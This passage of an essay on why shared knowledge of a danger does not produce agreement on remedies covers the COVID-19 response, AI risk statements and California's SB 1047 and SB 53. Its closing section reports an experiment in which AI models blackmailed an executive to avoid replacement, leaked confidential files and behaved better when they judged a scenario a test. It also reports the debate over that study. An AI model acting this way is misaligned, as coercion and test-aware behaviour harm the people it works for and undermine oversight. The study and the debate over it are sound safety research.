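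Cheap alternatives do not close the old plants, though. Worldwide fossil fuel emissions still rose slightly in 2025. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that the United States had the largest increase of any country, 133 million tonnes, as demand for electricity grew and power companies burned more coal.

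## COVID-19: a declared emergency and separate national responses

Unlike climate change, COVID-19 had a moment at which everyone heard the same alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did so for the new coronavirus on January 30, 2020. Governments had therefore already set up the kind of alarm that the commenter who answered Grace thought was missing, and it went off while the virus was still rare outside China.

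### The lost month

WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) gives 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths in China, and 83 cases in 18 other countries. The experts advising Tedros had disagreed a week earlier about whether to recommend a declaration. They now believed countries could still stop the virus by finding cases early, isolating and treating patients, tracing contacts and encouraging people to keep their distance. Every government could read this advice and knew the others could too.

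Most countries did little for about six weeks. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international review led by former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, called February 2020 "a lost month". Only a minority of countries took comprehensive measures, a handful before their first confirmed case. Many others waited until March, when they had widespread cases or their hospitals were filling up.

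The Panel says governments delayed because most did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Neither reason is a fear of looking foolish. A defender of the fire-alarm view could still answer that the response in February does not test that view, because common knowledge of the danger did not yet exist. Tedros had publicly acknowledged the emergency, but few heads of government had.

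That answer is somewhat persuasive, but it also suggests that an official alarm may achieve little. The WHO had declared five such emergencies since 2009, over swine flu, polio, Zika and two Ebola outbreaks, and most countries had got through them without long closures. The Panel noticed that many people did not seem to understand that this was the WHO's highest level of alarm. The January 30 statement also gave mixed instructions, urging strong measures but advising against restrictions on travel or trade, and it asked everyone to take the declaration as a sign of support for China.

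Countries that had already faced a similar epidemic did better. After SARS in 2003, governments in East and Southeast Asia set up new health agencies and clear chains of command, and in 2020 several of them quickly adapted their old plans. The Panel chose the 28 countries it studied partly because their results were very good or very bad, so the contrast may look sharper than it was. Still, the pattern fits the comments about fire drills on Yudkowsky's and Grace's essays, because governments that had practiced a response reacted better to the same alarm.

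Some governments acted at once by restricting entry. On January 31 the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, although the WHO had just advised against such measures.

### Two weeks in March

On March 11, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal force, since the regulations did not then use it. Italy had locked down its whole population two days earlier. Governments now moved fast. Almost 80% of the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks, according to *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020). By early April about half the world's people were under orders or advice to stay home. The world economy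 shrank by about 3% that year.

This supports the idea that people act once acting is plainly acceptable. Sebhatu and colleagues found that countries adopted measures sooner when more of their neighbors had already done so, allowing for each country's own cases, hospital capacity and population. Strong democracies were slower to start but more responsive to what nearby countries did. The researchers suggest that when nobody knows whether a policy works, adopting it along with others protects a government from accusations of lagging behind. Closing schools on March 5 was an extraordinary decision that a leader had to defend, but by March 20 leaders had to defend keeping them open.

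Some of the apparent copying may have been governments learning about the danger. Neighboring countries share travelers, and few people could get a test in early March, so a lockdown next door was also evidence that the virus was probably spreading at home. But local danger alone doesn't easily explain when governments acted. The Blavatnik School of Government's *What we learned from tracking every COVID-19 policy in the world*, which draws on data from 186 countries, found that most governments took similar steps in the two middle weeks of March, including many in places where the virus had hardly begun to spread. Some locked down too late and others arguably too soon.

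The governments watched one another and made their decisions separately, without any agreement. The Blavatnik researchers saw little cooperation between them in the pandemic's first year.

### Masks and vaccines

By March the world could make only about 60% of the protective equipment it needed. *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020), a note by World Trade Organization (WTO) staff, found that 80 countries and customs territories had banned or limited exports by April 23. Most of the restrictions covered medical goods such as masks and ventilators, but a few extended to food and toilet paper. Trade rules allow temporary bans during critical shortages. Of the 46 WTO members involved, counting the European Union as one, 13 had formally reported their measures, and the staff found the other members' measures on government websites and in the news.

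A country with masks to spare was safer in the short run if it kept them, whatever other countries did. The WTO note warned that export bans reduced the world's supply and might set off a "domino effect", in which countries stopped relying on trade and made everything at home at much higher cost. Each government could understand these risks and still prefer to keep its masks for its own nurses.

The European Union partly escaped the problem because it had a central authority. Germany banned most exports of protective equipment on March 4, even to Italy. The European Commission then put controls on exports leaving the EU, and within about two weeks Germany lifted its ban. Equipment could move between members again, but the EU-wide controls still applied to exports to other countries.

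Vaccines followed a similar course. In April 2020 the WHO and its partners launched COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and share them out. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. About 950 million of these were to go free to lower-income countries, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run the scheme. Richer countries could also buy through COVAX, but many made their own deals with manufacturers. By the spring of 2021 several of them, including the United States, Britain and Canada, had secured enough doses to cover their populations twice.

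COVAX had shipped only 30 million doses by mid-March 2021. The Independent Panel thought that more early funding would have helped COVAX secure supplies, and a surge of infections in India, one of the largest vaccine producers, had cut that country's exports. In September, COVAX lowered its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses (Medical Xpress, *Covax eyes vaccines for just 20% of people in poor nations*, 2021). Gavi reported that by then 80% of people in high- and upper-middle-income countries had received a first dose, compared with 20% in poorer ones. Two months later, Medical Xpress (2021) reported 143 injections per 100 people in high-income countries and fewer than 7 in low-income ones.

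Deliveries then sped up. COVAX had shipped nearly 1 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to Gavi. Gavi (2023) reports that the total had reached 1.97 billion by October 2023, and estimates that the doses had prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries by the end of 2022. When COVAX closed, 57% of people in those countries had received two doses, against a world average of 67%. So COVAX roughly reached its target, but almost two years late, when many of the people it could have protected had already caught the virus.

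Ignorance does not explain the delay. The Panel wrote in May 2021 that governments agreed they could not end the pandemic by vaccinating only their own people, yet were not sharing doses on the scale this implied. A year earlier, the WHO had set up a pool for sharing vaccine know-how and patents, which had received no contributions although 41 countries had endorsed it.

### A louder alarm and an unfinished treaty

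The Panel recommended a pandemic treaty, among other reforms. At a discussion of its findings, one speaker called the pandemic "the 'Chernobyl moment' of the 21st century" (Harvard Gazette, 2021). The treaty has taken far longer than the two conventions that followed Chernobyl. Anyone applying the five conditions drawn from past warning shots might have expected this, since governments' interests diverged and no remedy was ready.

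The WHO's members found it easier to agree on how to declare an emergency. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption. The amendments took effect in most countries in September 2025.

On May 20, 2025, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty, but only by postponing its most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. The treaty cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute well, although its headline is wrong about the signing.

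Countries accept in principle that they should share data on new pathogens quickly and share the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests fairly. They disagree about how to link these commitments. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to have easy access to the data, while poorer countries want a guarantee that they will get the vaccine later if they share a virus now. Some poorer countries would open the database only to users who register and sign contracts with the WHO. Each group can cite the events of 2020 to support its position. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, which helped companies develop vaccines remarkably fast, but poorer countries then had to wait for those vaccines. As with the Baruch Plan, the order of steps is part of the trouble, because a country that shares a sample first gives up its bargaining power.

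The agreement offers a partial answer, since participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. But the annex still has to define which manufacturers take part. Negotiators spent a week in September 2026 on laboratories, databases and the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that favors the poorer countries' position, reports a calm atmosphere and some convergence. An academic who follows the talks told KBIA that the mood was somber.

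Two more weeks of talks ended on November 13 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the new target, a year after the original deadline. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* reports that countries cannot consider ratifying the treaty before then, and 60 must do so for it to enter into force.

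On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, citing the organization's handling of COVID-19 among his reasons. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, reports that the US government says the withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026. The United States also rejected the amended regulations. The Panel and Trump both accepted that the pandemic had been a disaster, but the Panel concluded that the WHO needed more authority, while Trump concluded that the United States should leave it.

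### What carries over to AI

From the middle of March 2020, governments knew the danger and told one another about it daily, yet they still competed for masks and vaccines. This is good evidence that common knowledge of a danger does not make countries share something scarce. It is weaker evidence that an alarm would fail to restrain AI development, because the countries were competing for protection from the virus. The vaccine race also did a great deal of good. The United States had put $14 billion into vaccines, treatments and tests by November 2020, and regulators approved the first widely used vaccines within weeks of that date. A race to build more capable AI could instead increase the danger.

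The lockdowns of 2020 support the view that governments could stop a dangerous technology quickly, since democracies accepted huge economic losses for the sake of safety and did not need years to decide. But a country that locked down protected its own hospitals within weeks, even if its neighbors did nothing. Governments therefore needed neither a treaty nor inspectors, as in the version of the worked game where pacing is always the better choice. An AI developer that expects a rival to build the same system anyway has much less to gain by stopping alone.

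Many businesses lost money by closing during the pandemic and pressed to reopen, but no company or country could gain a lasting lead over others by spreading the virus. With AI, a company or country that continues development while the others pause might well gain such a lead.

The harm was also already under way in March 2020. Ministers could count the patients in intensive care and see the numbers fall some weeks after closures began. A government that slowed AI development to prevent a first catastrophe would have no such count, and if it succeeded, critics could say there had never been a danger. It would be closer to the position of governments in February, when the warning was official, the burdens of acting were immediate and most of the damage was still to come.

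Some governments did not stay cautious even after seeing the harm the virus caused. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Bulgaria saw what was happening in western Europe in March 2020, imposed restrictions early and largely avoided the first wave of deaths. The Blavatnik researchers found that some of the same eastern European governments waited too long to act that autumn, when everybody knew what the virus could do.

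## From the 2023 extinction statement to SB 1047: agreement on the risk, dispute over the remedy

On May 30, 2023, the heads of three competing AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement, written by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, called for making the reduction of that risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed it.

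The Center for AI Safety had something like the fire-alarm problem in mind when it organized its *Statement on AI Risk*. The preamble notes that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. One stated aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

The 2023 extinction statement largely succeeded in creating common knowledge among the three company heads who signed it. Each could see the other two names and knew that the others could see his. But this is only a partial test of what common knowledge does, because other powerful people did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Professors at Chinese universities had signed, but no government had endorsed the statement.

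### A sentence without a remedy

The statement gives no probability, no date and no account of how AI might cause extinction, so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign it. It also proposes no action and makes no one responsible for reducing the risk. In the worked game's terms, the three men told one another that a catastrophe would be very bad. They did not reveal how much of the danger each thought he could remove by holding back, or whether he would hold back if the others did.

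Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had made a specific request. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs did not arrange it quickly. This request is close to the kind of conditional pledge that can help in an assurance game. The institute also quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent reviews and limits on the growth of computing power, and argued that this point had arrived.

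When Kahn (2023) reported on the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the head of Stability AI. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among the early signatories. The total later passed 31,000, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, and no leading company paused.

The three company heads signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the pause letter, which would have interrupted their work. They may have thought a pause was the wrong remedy, or they may not have wanted to accept the setback to their companies. Yudkowsky didn't sign the pause letter either, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

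### What the signatories did next

Altman had already proposed a remedy. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* of May 16, 2023, he suggested licensing or registration for AI models above a certain level of capability. Later that month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but took this back within days.

All three companies chose their own measures to address the risk. In July 2023 they gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety testing. Within a year of signing the extinction statement, each had published a policy describing the dangerous capabilities it would test for, and all three kept releasing more capable models.

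Altman's view of licensing changed. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that at the same hearing he asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". In 2026 he urged Congress to fund more testing by the Commerce Department and to reject mandatory approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

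By then his company was accepting something close to licensing in practice. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the Trump administration. It released them to the public in July 2026 after getting what it called a green light from the government, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September Altman called the voluntary review of the next model a "productive process". A voluntary review leaves a company free, at least on paper, to release a model that officials dislike.

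### What SB 1047 would have required

If competition between companies were the main obstacle, they should have welcomed a rule that bound all of them. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed one in February 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of such models.

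The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. Harm on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision also counted if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

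Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut down all copies under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

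Under SB 1047, developers would have judged their own models rather than applying to the state for a license. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explains that a company could be sued if its model caused critical harm and would otherwise face only court orders. Pillsbury, a law firm, gives the maximum penalty as 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million.

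The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Michigan Public (2024) described it as a potential blueprint for national law.

### Who supported it and who opposed it

Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from the senator's office, also lists Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, as a supporter. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, warned in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that companies racing to build AGI might create systems that could help with biological weapons or unprecedented cyberattacks.

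Some opponents of SB 1047 denied the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called existential risk an illusion promoted by a few think tanks. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in 2023 that fear of AI deciding to kill people was a category error. Both men had financial interests in AI, but LeCun had held his view for years before anyone proposed such a law.

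Other opponents agreed there was a danger but rejected this remedy. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the goal of safe development, but that the federal government should handle threats such as biological weapons because they were matters of national security. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the company had not criticized a single provision. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but did not argue that the plans or tests would fail. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener said he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems with the bill after lawmakers amended it in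 August.

Opponents of the bill often stated their commercial objections openly. Meta warned that it would make California unfavorable for developing AI, ThePrint reports. OpenAI quoted a congresswoman's fear that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. The fear that companies would incorporate elsewhere was weak, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

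These groups overlap. OpenAI accepted the danger, preferred another remedy and had money at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, called SB 1047 well-intended but harmful to innovation, and Fortune (2024) notes that her own AI company had raised $230 million. The reasons opponents gave cannot establish why they opposed the bill.

Anthropic first wrote that it shared the bill's aims but did not support it in its existing form, and it proposed amendments. The legislature adopted many of them. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain. Of the three companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement, OpenAI opposed the bill, Google raised concerns and Anthropic gave it hesitant approval.

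A simple race between firms does not explain that well, since the rule would have bound all three. OpenAI did cite competition with China, and a California law could do little to restrain Chinese companies. But the bill did not limit how fast anyone could improve their models, so requiring written plans and audits probably would not have reduced an American lead by much.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also did not think the state had to leave the matter to Congress.

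Newsom's main objection was to regulating models by size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He also complained that it would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone had deployed them in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence that could adapt as the technology changed, and he worried about obstructing an industry in which California had 32 of the world's 50 leading companies.

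The objection to regulating by size has some force. State officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum was written into the bill, so a model that cost less would have stayed exempt even if it was dangerous. That is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. The argument for regulating by use suits harms such as a biased hiring program better than catastrophes, because a person seeking help with a weapon does not need a model that a hospital or power company has deployed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, adds that nobody could enforce limits on use against every user, or against the systems themselves.

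### The narrower law of 2025

Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to study the question. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener turned much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Those using over 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties only for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
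| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
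| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed certain federal or European rules as complying with California's.

SB 1047 and SB 53 make a useful comparison because they had the same sponsor, went to the same governor and addressed the same danger. Newsom acknowledged the danger when he vetoed SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 after Wiener changed the remedy. This is good evidence that the choice of remedy mattered, but SB 53 was also much cheaper for the companies, which gave them less reason to fight it.

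### The remedies now on offer

People who accept the risk now propose at least seven remedies, and many support several at once. The pause letter, for example, also asked for audits, liability and public money for safety research.

| Remedy | What it would involve | What would have to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audits | Companies publish safety plans and outsiders check them | Exposure changes what companies do before a disaster |
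| Liability | Companies pay for the harm their systems cause | Courts can trace the harm, and somebody survives to sue |
| Licensing | A regulator must approve powerful models | Officials can recognize a dangerous model in advance |
| Pacing with verification | Leading developers slow down together and let others check | Rivals will slow down if they can check, and the extra time makes AI safer |
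| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody builds AI far beyond human ability until set conditions hold | Regulators can separate it from useful, weaker AI |
| Halt | Governments stop all frontier training, perhaps for many years | States can enforce it, including against one another |
| Faster safety research | Governments and companies spend more on making AI controllable | Researchers can solve the problem before it is too late |

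Amodei endorsed pacing in a September 2026 essay. The proposed ban on superintelligence has the largest public following. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on October 22, 2025, with signatories as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Its organizers, too, wanted to create common knowledge, this time of opposition to a rush toward superintelligence. By 2026 more than 130,000 people had signed, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not.

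The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Someone who expects scientists to make superintelligence safe within a few years will read the conditions as Russell does, but someone who doubts that they ever will is in effect signing a permanent ban.

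### The beliefs behind the choice

Which remedy people prefer depends heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose that audits would halve the risk and a halt would remove it, and that someone considers losing the benefits of more advanced AI as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe. If that person puts the risk at 2%, audits would leave 1%, which they would prefer to losing those benefits. If they put it at 40%, audits would leave 20%, so they would prefer a halt. The preference switches at 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people who signed the 2023 statement could want very different laws.

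People also disagree about whether developers can learn from mistakes. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that learning from real-world use was vital to making AI safer, which is a reason to release models gradually. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. Altman's approach makes sense if early failures are small enough to survive, but if the first serious failure could be irreversible, developers may have nothing to learn from beforehand.

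Slowing or halting AI development depends on whether China and other rivals would do the same, and on whether anyone could verify that they had. Licensing or a halt would require giving governments a great deal of power over AI. Someone who fears a government misusing that power more than a company losing control of its system may agree that AI is dangerous and still prefer transparency or liability rules.

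### Are the disputes a cover?

One reply is that companies dispute remedies because they do not want any. Altman's record gives this some support. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as "high risk", a label that carried strict duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation but refused when they proposed making its own safety practices a legal minimum. Wiener similarly presented SB 1047 as formalizing evaluations that companies had already promised. OpenAI replied that such rules should be federal, but Altman later opposed federal approval too.

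The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, concludes from Altman's reversal that Altman cannot be trusted. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, offers a milder guess, that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. On either account, sincere disagreement about remedies was not the main cause of the reversal.

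But none of this evidence is decisive, even for OpenAI. The European lobbying came before the extinction statement and was not about extinction. Mandatory approval is also much stricter than SB 1047, so Altman could consistently reject mandatory approval and support a federal version of the California bill.

The reply is less convincing for other people. Someone whose objection is only an excuse should find another once lawmakers address it. Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 after the legislature adopted its amendments, and it later endorsed SB 53. Newsom also signed a bill once it took a form he could accept. People with nothing to gain from weak rules also disagree with one another, as Yudkowsky did with the organizers of the pause letter. Commercial interest probably explains much of OpenAI's opposition, but the disputes would continue without it.

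### Would stronger common knowledge narrow them?

Another reply is that the 2023 statement, a single sentence with signatures, was a weak signal, and that a stronger one would lead people to agree on a remedy. A stronger signal might help with disputes that depend on what others will do. A company that rejects pacing because it expects its rivals to cheat could change its mind if they publicly showed that they were as frightened as it was.

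Common knowledge would do less to settle the other disputes. People can all know that everyone considers the risk serious and still disagree about whether it is 2% or 40%, whether officials can recognize a dangerous model, and how far to trust a government with the power to stop one. Answering these questions requires evidence. An accident might supply some of it while also raising the alarm, much as the research linking the ozone hole to CFCs helped turn a 50% cut into a complete ban. For instance, if a small, cheap model helped somebody build a weapon, that would support Newsom's objection to regulating by size, but it would not settle whether legislators should respond with licensing or with liability.

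The record since 2023 supports this more limited view. Far more people signed the 2025 statement than the 2023 one, but the three company heads did not sign again once the statement included a call for a prohibition. Altman proposed licenses at his first Senate appearance and called prior approval disastrous at his second, though the danger had not become less widely acknowledged in between.

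## Why demonstrations of misalignment have not settled the argument

Researchers have tried to supply evidence about AI risk with misalignment demonstrations, experiments in which they make an AI system pursue aims its developers did not intend, or find that it already does. Anthropic released the most famous one in June 2025. It alarmed some researchers and left others unmoved. The result was common knowledge, since both groups had seen it and knew that the other had too, but they disagreed about what it showed.

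### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle would replace it that day with a system that shared the new aims. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

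Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but 12 of the 16 did so in more than half of their runs. The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. In one version, Alex had no assigned goal and faced replacement by a system with the same priorities. In another, Alex had a goal that conflicted with the company's but was guaranteed not to be replaced. A supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal then asked it for confidential blueprints.

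| Model (100 runs each) | Blackmail: conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Blackmail: threat of replacement only | Leaking blueprints: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

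When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model leaked a document. Forbidding the behavior made it less common but did not stop it. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs when it was told not to use personal affairs as leverage.

Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In the 21% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle 55% of the time. In the 65% where it wrote that it was in a test, it blackmailed him 6.5% of the time. Anthropic infers that its experiments may understate how badly models would behave in realistic settings. That is possible, but the model made its judgment and its threat in the same run, so runs already heading toward blackmail may have been more likely to include a claim that the situation was real. Asking the question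 also reduced blackmail from at least 86% of all runs to between 16% and 30%, depending on how often the model blackmailed Kyle in the runs where it did not say which it was.

### What the critics object to

The scenario was contrived, and Anthropic never hid this. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach and that anyone who took over from Kyle would agree with him. The team kept revising the prompts to make its own Claude models misbehave. In a post quoted on the forum page *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, lead author Aengus Lynch wrote that he had gone through hundreds of prompts and was shocked when they also worked on other companies' models. The important facts also appeared close together, which may have led the models to treat the affair as something they were meant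 to use. Anthropic raised this problem itself and knew of no such misbehavior in real use.

People disagree about how much this matters partly because they are asking different questions. An engineer who wants to know whether safety training has ruled out blackmail needs only one failure, however odd the circumstances. But an employer who wants to know how often an AI agent will act against the company learns almost nothing from a rate of 96%, because the researchers chose the situation for its ability to produce that result. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a dispute along these lines. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist attacked the scenarios as unrealistic, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the company would still not want Claude to blackmail anyone in them. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a blog post that defends such tests, suggests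 measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model toward extreme action, so that researchers could compare their own prompts with the ones businesses write.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they do not dismiss the danger. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" at a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every sign made by his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing, and he suspected that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got food or tickles.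 Funding for the field largely disappeared after Terrace published.

In their view, scheming research has similar weaknesses. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks a comparison condition and has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. Sinister cover stories can also make ordinary behavior look alarming. When researchers tell a model both to answer as many questions as it can and to shut itself down, it sometimes keeps answering, and people cite this as resistance to shutdown. People would not see the same wavering as a threat if the choice were between two desserts. They also argue that the story in the blackmail study steered the models so firmly that the study reveals little about how models would behave in less artificial circumstances.

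Some of these criticisms don't apply to the blackmail study, which had a comparison condition and reported rates as well as anecdotes. The suspicion that the models were just following instructions fits GPT-4.1 well, since it blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs with an assigned goal and never without one. But it poorly explains the behavior of Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed him in 86% of runs without an assigned goal and often did so against a direct order.

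The critics also doubt that the models intended anything. Anthropic wrote that the models chose harm intentionally, and quoted the reasoning they produced before acting. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a model can play many roles, and that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly tells us nothing about his own wishes. Anthropic concedes that a model's written reasoning may misdescribe the process that led to its action. Intent matters for predicting what a model will do in other situations, but it makes less difference to the damage, since leaked blueprints harm a company just as much if the model was only playing a part.

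### What later work found

By 2026 the original result was hard to reproduce. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts meant to improve ethical reasoning, reran both scenarios on models from several companies. The models clearly refused to leak files, and their blackmail runs ended in refusals or in hedging that a length limit cut short. The study concludes that a real test would now need harder, less widely known scenarios.

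A skeptic can take the success of Anthropic's retraining as proof that the blackmail was an ordinary defect with an ordinary fix. A worried researcher can reply that companies have just trained their models to pass a well-known test. The available details suggest that the retraining did more than that. According to Blockport's *Anthropic: Claude stopped blackmailing engineers after retraining*, Anthropic first trained smaller models on scenarios that mirrored the test, which cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When it rewrote the training answers to explain why the behavior was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. If memorizing the test were enough, the first method should have worked better. But Anthropic also concluded that the tendency came mainly from what the models had learned before any safety training, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the company still regards agentic misalignment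 as an active problem.

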